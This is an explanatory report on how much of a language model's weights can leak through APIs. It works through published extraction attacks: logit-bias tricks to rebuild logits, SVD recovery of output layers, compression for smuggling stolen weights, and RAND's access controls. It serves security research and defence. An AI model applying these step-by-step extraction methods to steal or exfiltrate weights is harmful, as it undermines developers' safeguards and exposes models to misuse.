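# How much of a model's weights leaks through interfaces that return logits, activations, gradients or fine-tuned adapters

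## What these interfaces return and what counts as leaking weights

A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers in those calculations that training sets. Together with the architecture (the plan of which operation follows which), the weights define the model, and anyone who has both can run it, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Developers of the most capable language models therefore usually keep the weights on their own servers. Customers, researchers and auditors use an interface, most often an application programming interface (API), that accepts an input and returns an answer. Every answer carries some information about the weights because it depends on them, and an attacker who collects enough answers may be able to infer the weights. Computer scientists call this model extraction or model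 stealing.

When the American research organisation RAND (2024) consulted security and AI specialists for its report on protecting model weights, their views of extraction ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Some of that disagreement may come from the word "interface", which covers both chat windows that return text and research tools that may return every intermediate number the model computes.

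### The path of one token

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token that could come next. It carries each token from layer to layer as a vector called the hidden state, whose length is the hidden width. An example of the sizes involved is LLaMA 65B, whose 65 billion weights Meta released to researchers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives its vocabulary as 32,000 tokens and its hidden width as 8,192.

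The model first looks up the current token's row in the embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. That row becomes the first hidden state, which then passes through a stack of layers (80 in LLaMA 65B) that each change it twice.

Attention changes the hidden state first, by bringing in information from earlier tokens. A normalisation step rescales the hidden state to a standard size and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Three weight matrices then turn the result into a query, a key and a value. The model multiplies the current token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives one score per token. It converts the scores into proportions that add up to one and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. A fourth matrix maps this sum back to the hidden width, and the model adds the result to the hidden state.

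The second change comes from the feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. After another normalisation, a matrix expands the vector to a greater length, a fixed non-linear function acts on the entries, and a further matrix brings the vector back to 8,192 numbers, which the model again adds to the hidden state. The entries of the longer vector are the block's neurons. (LLaMA and many later models use an extra matrix here that scales the neurons up or down.)

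After the last layer and a final normalisation, the output layer *W* turns the hidden state *h* into logits, one score for each vocabulary token:

*z* = *W h*

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ), whose logarithms are the logprobs. The software uses the probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In LLaMA 65B, the output layer is a 32,000 by 8,192 matrix with about 262 million weights, roughly 0.4 per cent of the model.

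The software that runs the model can read or overwrite the values at any of these steps: the embedding, the queries, keys and values, the neurons, the hidden state between two layers, or the logits. All the intermediate values are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed. The software can also run the calculation backwards. This backward pass starts from a loss, a single number that measures how wrong an output was, and computes how the loss would change if any activation or weight changed slightly. Those rates of change are called gradients.

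### From text to adapters

An interface can expose any of this. The table runs roughly from the poorest answer to the richest.

| Answer | What the user receives | What researchers and auditors need it for |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The tokens that the model generates | Testing abilities; trying to provoke harmful output |
| Top few logprobs | Log-probabilities of the likeliest next tokens | Measuring confidence; scoring multiple-choice tests |
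| Full logits | A score for every token in the vocabulary | Comparing two versions of a model closely; finding how probable a given text is under the model |
| Final hidden state | The last vector before the output layer | Search; training small classifiers on the vector |
| Activations inside every layer | Hidden states, attention values, neurons | Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs; monitors for deceptive behaviour |
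| Activation gradients | How a loss or output changes with an input or activation | Tracing an answer to the words that drove it; constructing inputs that make the model fail |
| Parameter gradients | How a loss changes with each weight | Trying new training methods; tracing behaviour to training examples |
| Fine-tuned adapters | Small matrices that training has fitted to the model | Specialised versions; testing whether further training brings out dangerous abilities |

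Commercial services have mostly exposed only a model's final outputs. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model that returned full logits, though several returned the top few logprobs. Many providers also sell training. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides commercial interfaces into prediction APIs, which answer queries, and training APIs, which build custom models.

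An activation gradient at a hidden state of LLaMA 65B has 8,192 entries, one for each number in the vector, while a full parameter gradient has 65 billion. The adapter's place at the end of the table is the most debatable. A LoRA adapter, the most common type, is a pair of small matrices *A* and *B* whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix *M*, so the layer computes with *M* + *BA*. Training uses many gradients to produce *A* and *B*, but the user receives only the final matrices, which may reveal less than the gradients would have.

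The table also leaves out whether the user can write activations as well as read them. With read-only access, a user who wants to know how a layer responds to a particular vector must first find a text that produces it, and there may be no such text. With chosen-activation access, the user inserts the vector directly and reads the result. Researchers use this to copy an activation from one run into another to find out which part of the model causes a behaviour, or to add a vector to the hidden state to push the output in some direction. But an attacker can use it to query each layer separately with any input, and a single layer is far easier to reverse-engineer than the whole model.

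### Copying a model's behaviour and recovering its weights

Model extraction can mean either functional copying or parameter recovery. In functional copying, the attacker sends the target model many queries and trains another model on the queries and answers. The copy's weights need not resemble the target's. In parameter recovery, the attacker treats the answers as equations in which the target's weights are the unknowns, and solves for them.

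*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes the goals an attacker might have when copying a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category. The easiest is task accuracy, which means the copy gives the right answer as often as the target does. Fidelity means the copy gives the target's answer, right or wrong, on inputs from a chosen distribution. A copy that corrects the target's mistakes therefore gains accuracy but loses fidelity. Functional equivalence requires the same output on every possible input, and exact extraction requires identical weights.

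Functional copying reaches the first goal with few queries. Jagielski and colleagues took a classifier that read digits in photographs of house numbers with 97.36 per cent accuracy and gave the attacker its training images without the labels. With 250 queries, the attacker trained a copy that was 95.82 per cent accurate. Equivalence was harder to reach. In a second experiment, on small pictures of clothing, they repeatedly trained copies on one target's answers. The copies agreed with the target on 93.4 per cent of ordinary test images but only 60.2 per cent of random noise images. Giving the copies the target's starting weights and order of training data raised agreement only slightly, to 93.7 and 65.7 per cent. These are small image classifiers, so the percentages will not carry over to language models, but the disagreement came from chance differences between training runs, down to the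 arithmetic of the graphics processor, and these are present in any large training run.

An attacker who wants the real model thus has reason to go after the weights. Recovered weights would also let the attacker inspect the target's internal workings, which a behavioural copy does not reproduce. Whether anyone can recover them at scale is disputed. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that complete recovery remains impractical for models with billions of parameters, but that partial recovery of key components is possible. However, the survey's formal threat model gives the attacker only prompts and outputs, so its conclusion doesn't automatically apply to interfaces that return activations or gradients.

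### Changes to the weights that no output can reveal

Exact extraction is usually impossible for a reason that has little to do with defences. Take a network with one input *x* and two neurons, where ReLU(*t*) means *t* if *t* is positive and zero otherwise:

*f*(*x*) = 3 · ReLU(2*x*) + 5 · ReLU(*x* − 1)

At *x* = 2 the first neuron contributes 12 and the second contributes 5, so the output is 17. Swapping the neurons, so that the first computes 5 · ReLU(*x* − 1) and the second computes 3 · ReLU(2*x*), changes the list of weights but not the output at any *x*, so no one can tell the two networks apart by querying them. Such a change is called a symmetry, and a layer of *n* neurons has *n*! orderings that all give the same outputs.

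Other changes to the weights also leave the function the same. For example, multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten gives 0.3 · ReLU(20*x*). This rescaling depends on ReLU, whereas the swap works with any non-linear function. Jagielski and colleagues add the case of a dead neuron, which never contributes to the output, so its weights could be almost anything. At the output layer of a transformer, any invertible matrix *A* gives *W h* = (*WA*)(*A*⁻¹*h*), so logits alone are not enough to tell *W* from *WA*.

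Parameter recovery therefore means recovery up to symmetries. This barely limits the attacker, since a network with its neurons reordered works just as well. Richer interfaces also remove some of the ambiguity. For example, an interface that returns each neuron's value by position reveals the order in which the developer's copy stores the neurons.

An attacker also does not need every weight at full precision. RAND advises developers to assume that four bits per weight are enough, because models rounded that coarsely still perform decently. It also warns that a quarter of the weights might be dangerous in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its blocks for any given token, but it is unclear whether 1 per cent would be of any use. Leakage is therefore a matter of degree. Carlini and colleagues recovered only the output layers of two OpenAI models, which is a real leak of weights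 but does not give an attacker a working model. An interface amounts to read access when an attacker can feasibly recover the weights, up to symmetries, from its answers.

### What the attacker has

The attacker here is a user of the interface who sends inputs and studies the answers. This user may be a paying customer or a researcher with special permissions. Burglary, bribery and hacking are separate problems. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, two of which are extraction and functional copying. Carlini and colleagues also exclude side channels, such as the time the server takes to reply.

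It is prudent to assume that the attacker knows the architecture. RAND considers it harder to protect than the weights, which fill terabytes for large models, because the architecture is much smaller, many staff need it for their work, and an engineer can memorize it.

The attacker may also hold many accounts. A limit on each customer does little to stop an attacker who controls a thousand accounts, so RAND recommends looking for suspicious patterns across all users to detect attacks made through fictitious accounts. The attacker's remaining limits are money, queries and time.

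### The case for narrow interfaces

Developers already justify API access partly on these grounds. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 OpenAI statement that third parties use its most capable models through an API "so the model weights, source code, and other sensitive information remain controlled". Theft is a concern because a thief avoids the cost of producing the weights, which is most of the expense. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens.

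The third of RAND's five security levels is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. At that level, RAND recommends that even authorised staff have no direct read access to any copy of the weights. They should use the weights only through software that "reduces risk of the weights being illegitimately copied", and RAND describes three ways to arrange this.

The first is a set of fixed functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as hard to abuse. The public may send text and receive tokens or logits. Trusted researchers may have two more functions for fine-tuning. One accepts embedding vectors and returns the results of the final layer, and the other accepts gradients at the final layer and returns gradients at the inputs. In the terms used above, these two functions provide chosen-activation access at the bottom of the model and activation gradients, so even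 a "narrow" interface can allow quite a lot of access. RAND excludes functions that look harmless but can be used to extract weights. For example, someone could repeatedly run code that reads one weight by its index until they had read them all. RAND also warns that an engineer who can run the model with any loss function and see the resulting loss can easily extract the weights.

The second arrangement lets researchers run any code next to the weights but caps the total output, for example at under 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. RAND's illustrative quotas are looser. An attacker who controlled fifty accounts, each allowed a gigabyte a month, could remove 600 gigabytes in a year, more than half of a one-terabyte model. The third arrangement is an isolated room or network where engineers have full freedom but no data storage device enters or leaves.

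RAND concedes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research fits none of the three, because it gives full access to the weights. RAND's examples also include no rule for interfaces that return inner-layer activations or parameter gradients but not the weights. Outside interpretability researchers and auditors would most often want these interfaces.

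## Counting how much one answer can reveal

Two counts put an upper bound on what an attacker can learn from an interface. The bit count compares the number of bits the interface returns with the number of bits in the weights. The equation count compares the number of independent equations with the number of unknown weights. Either count can show that an attacker has too little information to recover a model, but not that an attack will succeed.

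### Bits returned and bits in the weights

An answer of *b* bits can take 2ᵇ different values, so *n* such answers can take at most 2ⁿᵇ combinations of values. An attacker cannot use them to tell apart more than 2ⁿᵇ models, because two models that give the same answers look identical. This limit holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and chooses each query based on earlier answers. If the weights take up *M* bits, the attacker needs at least *M*/*b* answers to recover them.

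Some attacks come close to this limit. Carlini and colleagues studied an interface that returns only the most likely token but lets the user first raise or lower the logits of up to 300 tokens. An answer that picks one of 300 tokens carries about 8.2 bits. By their formula, measuring one logit to 18 bits of precision takes at least 3.0 queries on average, and their best attack took 3.7.

Usually the gap is far larger. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, attacked 32 open models through an interface that returns one sampled token and its logprob. They used 20,000 prompts and sampled each up to a million times, for up to 20 billion answers. At roughly 33 bits per answer, that is about six times as many bits as there are in the weights of OLMo-3 7B, one of their targets. From these answers they estimated one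 number, the hidden width, with an average error of 23 per cent across the models. Most of the bits reflected the randomness of sampling or repeated what earlier answers had shown.

### Equations and unknowns

Each number an interface returns gives the attacker one equation in which the weights are the unknowns. Solving for ten weights generally takes ten equations. With only nine, many different sets of weights would produce the same answers, and the attacker could not tell which set was right.

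Ten equations may still not be enough, because some may follow from the others. The two-neuron network described earlier, *f*(*x*) = 3 · ReLU(2*x*) + 5 · ReLU(*x* − 1), returns 6*x* for every *x* between 0 and 1. A thousand queries in that range give a thousand equations, but they reveal only that the first neuron's two weights multiply to 6. The second neuron outputs 0 in that range. A query at *x* = 2 reveals its presence by returning 17 instead of the 12 that 6*x* would give.

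A system with enough independent equations to determine the weights can also be too hard to solve. In a deep network, the weights of different layers multiply each other and pass through non-linear functions, so the equations are non-linear, and computers can't solve them as routinely as they solve linear ones.

The equation count can also underestimate what an attacker can recover, because it assumes that a weight can take any value, while stored weights come from a limited set. For example, if *a* and *b* are whole numbers between 0 and 99, the single equation 100*a* + *b* = 1,234 has only one solution, *a* = 12 and *b* = 34. Developers often round weights to 8 or 4 bits, and Carlini and colleagues suggest that rounding could let an attacker resolve the ambiguity that symmetries leave in the output layer, since only one version of the matrix would land on the permitted values. They add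 that finding this version is NP-hard in general, meaning nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. For rounded weights, then, only the bit count is a strict limit, and the equation count is a guide to what an attacker can do with ordinary algebra.

### An example model with 70.6 billion weights

Llama 3.1 70B is a good example because Meta has published both its weights and its dimensions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) lists 80 layers, a hidden width of 8,192, a feed-forward width of 28,672 and a vocabulary rounded to 128,000 tokens. Hugging Face configuration files for models of this shape list 128,256 tokens and show that the embedding and the output layer are separate matrices.

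The attention part of each layer has 64 heads, which work in parallel, but only eight sets of keys and values. The query matrix and the matrix that maps back to the hidden width are therefore 8,192 by 8,192, while the key and value matrices are 8,192 by 1,024. These four matrices have 151 million weights in total. The feed-forward block has three matrices of 8,192 by 28,672, or 705 million weights. The 80 layers together have 68.45 billion weights, and the embedding and the output layer have another 1.05 billion each. The total is 70.55 billion, which matches the formula that Ellis and colleagues give for Llama-type models. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 1.13 trillion bits, or 141 gigabytes.

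Symmetries reduce the number of unknowns only slightly. Carlini and colleagues prove that rotating the hidden state in this type of transformer, and adjusting the matrices around it to match, can leave every logit the same. A rotation in 8,192 dimensions has about 33.6 million free parameters, or 0.05 per cent of the model's total.

The table divides 1.13 trillion bits by the size of each kind of answer. It assumes 16 bits for every returned number and 17 for a token's identity, since 2¹⁷ is just over the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. The adapter has rank 16 (the inner dimension shared by its two small matrices) and covers every matrix in the 80 layers.

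| Answer | Bits in one answer | Fewest answers that could hold the model |
|---|---|---|
| One token of text | 17 | 66 billion |
| Top five logprobs, with their tokens | 165 | 6.8 billion |
| Full logits for one token | 2.05 million | 550 thousand by size, 8.5 million without repetition |
| One hidden state | 131 thousand | 8.6 million |
| Activation gradient at one hidden state | 131 thousand | 8.6 million |
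| Hidden state after every layer, for one token | 10.5 million | 108 thousand |
| One LoRA adapter | 3.3 billion | 341 |
| One parameter gradient | 1.13 trillion | 1 |

Returning as many bits as the model contains takes about 600,000 times fewer tokens if the interface sends back the hidden state after every layer instead of text. The model accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so a single long prompt could be enough. Interpretability researchers routinely collect this much data. If RAND's suggested cap of 1 per cent of the weights' size per year applied to such an interface, a researcher could read about 1,080 tokens' worth of hidden states a year.

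The last two rows make the leak look larger than it is. An adapter's entries depend on the user's training data and random starting values as well as on the frozen weights. A parameter gradient for a short text is highly redundant. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product of the vector that entered the matrix and the activation gradient at its output. If the matrix is 8,192 by 8,192, 16,384 numbers therefore determine all 67 million entries of that gradient. The gradient for a longer text is the sum of one such product per token, so it can contain more independent numbers, but they are mixed together.

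### Why 128,256 logits carry only 8,192 free numbers

The logits have the same problem. A model with a hidden width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens might have an output layer with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The hidden state (2, 5) then gives the logits 2, 5 and 7, and the hidden state (1, −4) gives 1, −4 and −3. The third logit is always the sum of the first two. This rule is a fact about the output layer, and a user can work it out from two answers, after which the third logit reveals nothing new.

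In the example model, each logit is a weighted sum of the same 8,192 entries of the hidden state. Anyone who knows the output layer can take 8,192 suitable logits, solve for the hidden state and calculate the other 120,064. All the logit vectors therefore lie in a space of at most 8,192 dimensions, a property that Ellis and colleagues call the softmax bottleneck. Logprobs behave almost identically, because the softmax only subtracts the same constant from every logit in an answer.

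The first 8,192 answers can thus supply 128,256 new numbers each, or 1.05 billion in all, exactly the size of the output layer. Every later answer supplies at most 8,192. Covering the remaining 69.5 billion weights at that rate takes about 8.5 million answers, nearly the same as for hidden states. Full logits can therefore reveal a lot about the output layer, but little more than the final hidden state does about the layers beneath it. The drop from 128,256 new numbers per answer to 8,192 also lets an attacker find the hidden width using singular values, a standard way to count the dimensions that a set of vectors fills.

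Even 8,192 is an upper limit. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has a hidden width of 768, but when Carlini and colleagues collected 10,000 of its final hidden states, they found only 757 distinct directions at ordinary precision. A more precise calculation revealed the other 11, but the hidden states hardly varied along them, so an attacker who reads rounded answers would learn almost nothing from those directions.

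### Compression makes the target smaller

The table sets the target at 16 bits per weight, four times what RAND assumes a thief needs. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much further the weights can shrink in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Most compression methods have to produce a model that runs efficiently, but a thief can ignore that constraint and use computing time afterwards to repair the model.

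The method cuts each weight matrix into short groups, replaces each group with the nearest entry in a small codebook, and compresses the remaining error in the same way, up to four times. After the theft, the attacker rebuilds approximate weights from the codebook and retrains the model to reduce the damage from compression. For Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the retraining used 1 billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the original training data. The scores below are for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25 per cent, and the model's loss on web text, where lower is better.

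| Qwen2-1.5B | MMLU, per cent | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits per weight | 56.5 | 3.28 |
| 2.03 bits per weight | 55.5 | 3.33 |
| 1.15 bits per weight | 54.9 | 3.69 |
| 0.58 bits per weight | 48.4 | 4.27 |
| Random weights, same retraining | 25.6 | 6.07 |

The random-weights test shows that the knowledge survived in the compressed weights and that retraining did not simply teach the model the answers again. AQLM, a leading existing method, fell to chance at 1.15 bits.

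The result at 1.15 bits is about 14-fold compression with some drop in performance, though Brown and colleagues describe it as 16-fold with none. The drop is clearer on web text than on MMLU. Loss on web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which means that the model gave the actual next word-piece about a third less probability on average. Eight-fold compression, at 2.03 bits, is the better-supported figure for a nearly intact model. The larger Qwen2-7B did worse at similar rates, dropping from 70.5 to 61.2 per cent on MMLU at 2.26 bits and to 48.5 at 1.5 bits, although it received only 50 million tokens of retraining. Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama-3-70B could shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight, but that estimate rests on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and nobody ran the compressed model to see whether it still worked.

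If the example model still worked at 1.15 bits per weight, the target would fall to 81 billion bits. Extracting that much would take at least 4.8 billion tokens instead of 66 billion if the interface returned only text, or about 7,700 tokens instead of 108,000 if it returned hidden states after every layer.

Compression lowers the theoretical minimum, but an ordinary user can't take advantage of it, because they can't request a codebook and must work backwards from the answers the model computes. The attacker in the paper has already broken into the server and can read the weights, so they can compress them before hiding them in the model's normal output. The paper assumes a model of 1.8 trillion weights and 200,000 accounts controlled by the attacker, with a tenth of the output bits available for smuggling. By its formula, smuggling the weights out through text alone would take 6,000 days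 without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If each account also received one image a day, it would take 118 days without compression and four with it. Thirty-two-fold compression means half a bit per weight, slightly beyond the point where Qwen2-1.5B lost eight points on MMLU.

### Approximate copies, predictable answers and idle weights

Compression is still relevant only if the attacker wants some version of the original weights. Copying the model's behavior doesn't require them, so neither count limits it. For example, 250 queries were enough to copy the house-number classifier. The 66 billion tokens in the table offer no protection against such imitation, especially if the attacker starts from an open model already trained on the language.

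For parameter recovery, however, the minimum is usually far too low, because answers are partly predictable. Text carries 17 bits per token only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. In Brown and colleagues' tests, Qwen2-7B had a loss of 2.55 on web text, which converts to 3.7 bits per token. If an attacker could predict the example model's output equally well, the minimum would rise from 66 billion tokens to about 307 billion, and much of the remaining unpredictability would come from random sampling.

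Some weights also have no effect on the answers an attacker collects, so no analysis could recover them from those answers. A row of the embedding matrix matters only when its token appears in the input. The 108 thousand tokens in the table are fewer than the 128,256 in the vocabulary, so even if every one were different, at least 20,600 rows, with 169 million weights, would go unused. An attacker who wants the model only for English may not need these rows, since the Llama Team added 28,000 tokens to the vocabulary to support other languages, and English use could do without many of them.

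## Logits and the recovery of the output layer

The first 8,192 full logit vectors from the example model supply as many independent numbers as its output layer has weights, by the equation count. Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker can use ordinary linear algebra to recover the layer from such vectors, except for one unknown square matrix. The output layer has 1.05 billion of the model's 70.55 billion weights, or about 1.5 per cent.

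### The attack on a four-token model

Take a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden width of two. Its output layer *W* has the rows (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 3). The attacker knows neither these numbers nor the width, and sends three prompts. Inside the model the prompts produce the hidden states (1, 1), (2, −1) and (4, 1), which the attacker never sees. The interface returns these logits:

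| Token | First prompt | Second prompt | Third prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | −3 | 3 |

The third column is twice the first plus the second. A fourth prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns, because any hidden state with two entries is a mixture of (1, 1) and (2, −1). Since two columns are enough to produce every possible answer, the attacker concludes that the hidden width is two.

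To find such a pattern among thousands of columns, the attacker stacks the answers side by side in a matrix *Q* and computes its singular values, which measure how far the columns spread out in each independent direction. In this example they are 12.5, 4.4 and 0, and since two of them are non-zero, the width is 2. In a real model, rounding errors turn the zeros into small positive numbers, so Carlini and colleagues sort the values from largest to smallest and look for the place where they drop by the biggest factor.

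This only works if the number of prompts exceeds the model's width. When Carlini and colleagues queried Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, each new prompt added another large singular value until there were 2,048, and further prompts added none.

The same answers also contain the output layer. Suppose the attacker keeps the first two columns and reads them as a matrix *W̃* with the rows (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3) and (3, −3). Every row of *W̃* is the true row of *W* multiplied by the same two-by-two matrix:

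*W̃* = *W G*, where *G* has the rows (1, 2) and (1, −1)

For example, the second token's true row is (1, 1), and (1, 1) times *G* is (2, 1). The attacker doesn't know *G* because its columns are the first two hidden states. Carlini and colleagues use a more accurate version of this step. They factor all of *Q* by singular value decomposition into *U Σ V*ᵀ and take *U Σ* as the recovered layer. This also equals *W* times an unknown square matrix, but it uses all the answers, so rounding errors affect it less.

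An attacker who knew the hidden states could find *G* and solve for *W* exactly. Carlini and colleagues cite a similar 2021 attack on models with a public body and a private final layer, where the attacker can compute the hidden states. An interface that returns the final hidden state with the logits would reveal the output layer in the same way.

In the example model, *G* has 8,192 × 8,192 entries, or 67 million unknown numbers, while the layer has 1.05 billion, so the attacker has determined about 94 per cent of the layer's free parameters. With *W̃* they can calculate a full logit vector from 8,192 of its entries, or test whether a given vector could have come from this model. However, *W̃* distorts the angles between token rows, which an attacker would need to tell which tokens the model treats as similar. In the toy model, the true rows of the first two tokens are 45 degrees apart, but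 the recovered rows are 37 degrees apart.

### Rebuilding logits from five logprobs

The attack needs full logit vectors, but the commercial interfaces of early 2024 returned at most a few logprobs. Several also let users set a logit bias, a number added to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. Developers use it to block unwanted words or force the output into a fixed format. OpenAI allowed a bias between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens.

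Logit bias allows an attacker to push any token into the top five and read its logprob. The returned number is not yet the logit, because the softmax subtracts a constant that depends on all the logits, including the biased ones. Carlini and colleagues remove this constant by comparing the token with a reference token, usually the likeliest one. If *R* is the reference token, *i* is the token of interest, *B* is the bias added to *i*, and *y* stands for the returned logprobs, then:

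*z*ᵢ − *z*_R = *y*ᵢ − *y*_R − *B*

Suppose the likeliest token has a logit of 12 and an obscure token has −3. A bias of 20 raises the obscure token to 17, which puts it 5 ahead. Their logprobs also differ by 5, because the softmax subtracts the same amount from both. Subtracting the bias of 20 gives −15, the true gap between −3 and 12. The attacker never learns the absolute level of the logits but can set the likeliest token's logit to zero, because shifting every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities.

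Each answer contains five logprobs, one for the reference token and four that are new. A full vector for the example model's 128,256 tokens so takes about 32,000 queries, and 8,192 such vectors take about 263 million. Finding only the width takes roughly a sixteenth as many queries, because the attacker can measure only the same 8,200 or so tokens for each vector.

Carlini and colleagues also found a way to get logits from several hidden states with one query. They give one token a large bias, so that the model keeps repeating it, and four other tokens a slightly smaller bias, so that they stay in the top five without being chosen. Each repetition changes the text the model is continuing and so produces a new hidden state. A query that generates *m* tokens therefore reveals 4*m* logits. This reduces the number of queries more than the price, because providers charge by the token.

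Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and the same reference-token method. They also had to deal with OpenAI's API returning several slightly different answers to the same query, possibly because different machines were running copies of the model. An attacker who mixes these answers gets a corrupted vector.

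Their solution is to leave the two most likely tokens unbiased in every query. The gap between their logprobs does not depend on the bias given to other tokens, so it identifies the version of the model that answered. Each query then yields three useful logprobs instead of four, and the attacker must collect enough answers from one version. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo with four versions, they estimated that this raises the number of queries per full vector from 25,000 to 133,000 and the total price from $512 to $2,724.

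Finlayson and colleagues also point out that each vector takes fewer queries after the first few thousand. Once the attacker has as many independent vectors as the hidden width, they only need to measure that many logits of each new vector and can calculate the rest. For the example model, this reduces the queries per vector from about 32,000 to about 2,000. One person could collect the initial vectors and publish them for everyone else to use. Getting full logits with fewer queries would then help with functional copying, since they provide much more information about each answer than a single token does.

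### Rebuilding logits from less

An attacker who sees only the highest logprob can still measure other tokens' probabilities. Lowering a token's logit by 1 divides its softmax term by *e*, which leaves slightly more probability for every other token. If the token had a probability of 1 per cent, the top token's logprob rises by about 0.0063, and the attacker can calculate the 1 per cent from that rise. The method needs one query per token, after an initial query to measure the top logprob with no logits changed. It is imprecise for rare tokens, because lowering the logit of a token with a probability of one in a billion changes the top logprob by less than a billionth, and rounding hides most of the difference.

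Even an interface without logprobs leaks logits if it has logit bias. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs only the model's most likely token. The paper uses the recovered probabilities to reconstruct hidden prompts, but the method works just as well for an attack on the weights. The attacker searches for the smallest bias that makes the model output a chosen token. If that token's logit is 15 below the highest, biases of 50 and 25 are enough, but 12.5 is not. The gap must then lie between 12.5 and 25, and each further query halves the range.

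Carlini and colleagues made this faster by setting the bias of many tokens at once. The token the model returns must have a biased logit at least as high as every other token's, so a single answer gives hundreds of inequalities. A program then computes the range of values still possible for each logit. Their best version picks biases that give every token a similar chance of being returned, because the attacker learns little from a predictable answer.

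They measured how precisely each method recovered the logits and how many queries it took. All the methods in the table use logit bias.

| What the interface returns | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | Four tokens and a reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top five logprobs | Five tokens without a reference | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top logprob | Lowering one token by 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
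| Top token only | Binary search on one token | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Top token only | Many tokens at once | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Top token only | Many tokens with similar chances | 18.0 | 3.7 |

The second method should have been the fastest, at 0.2 queries per logit, but it needed more because a large bias gives the five tokens nearly all the probability. The formula subtracts two almost equal numbers, which magnifies rounding errors, so the attacker has to repeat queries with other biases. Finlayson and colleagues ran into the same problem.

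Without logprobs, the best attack needs about fifteen times as many queries but still achieves 18 bits of precision. For the example model, that means about 3.9 billion queries instead of 263 million.

### Results on open and commercial models

Carlini and colleagues first tested the attack with full logits on six open models, so that they could compare the results with the true weights.

| Model | True width | Width found | Error per weight |
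|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The recovered width was within one of the true width for every model except GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states barely use 11 of their 768 dimensions. The last column gives the root-mean-square difference between the recovered and true output layers. For comparison, a randomly initialised layer differs from the true weights by about 2 × 10⁻², which is 400 times the error for LLaMA 65B and about 33 times the error for GPT-2 XL.

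Carlini and colleagues calculated these errors after choosing the matrix that best aligned the recovered layer with the true weights. An attacker could not do this without already having the true weights, so the small errors do not mean that an attacker would obtain them. Although the alignment matrix has 67 million adjustable entries, it would not make just any matrix look like a good match. LLaMA 65B has 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, so aligning an unrelated random matrix would account for only about a quarter of the variation in the true weights.

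With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues then attacked five of its models through the public API. They used the reference-token method with top-five logprobs.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer | Error per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not attempted |
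| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not attempted |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. It asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the two gpt-3.5-turbo widths, and they deleted the data afterwards. They write that both attacks worked on all five models, but their table of results marks the recovery of the output layer as not carried out for three of them, to protect the weights. The attacks on commercial models therefore recovered two output layers, for $16 in total, and five widths. An attacker who can find gpt-3.5-turbo's width needs only more of the same measurements to recover its output layer.

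Carlini and colleagues also used the logits to infer which type of normalisation ada and babbage use. LayerNorm, one of the two common types, subtracts the average of the hidden state's entries from each entry, which removes one dimension. A learned offset added afterwards normally hides this loss. If the attacker subtracts the average logit vector from every logit vector, the offset cancels and the number of large singular values drops by one. The researchers saw this drop in both OpenAI models but not in Gopher-7B, a Google DeepMind model that uses the other common type.

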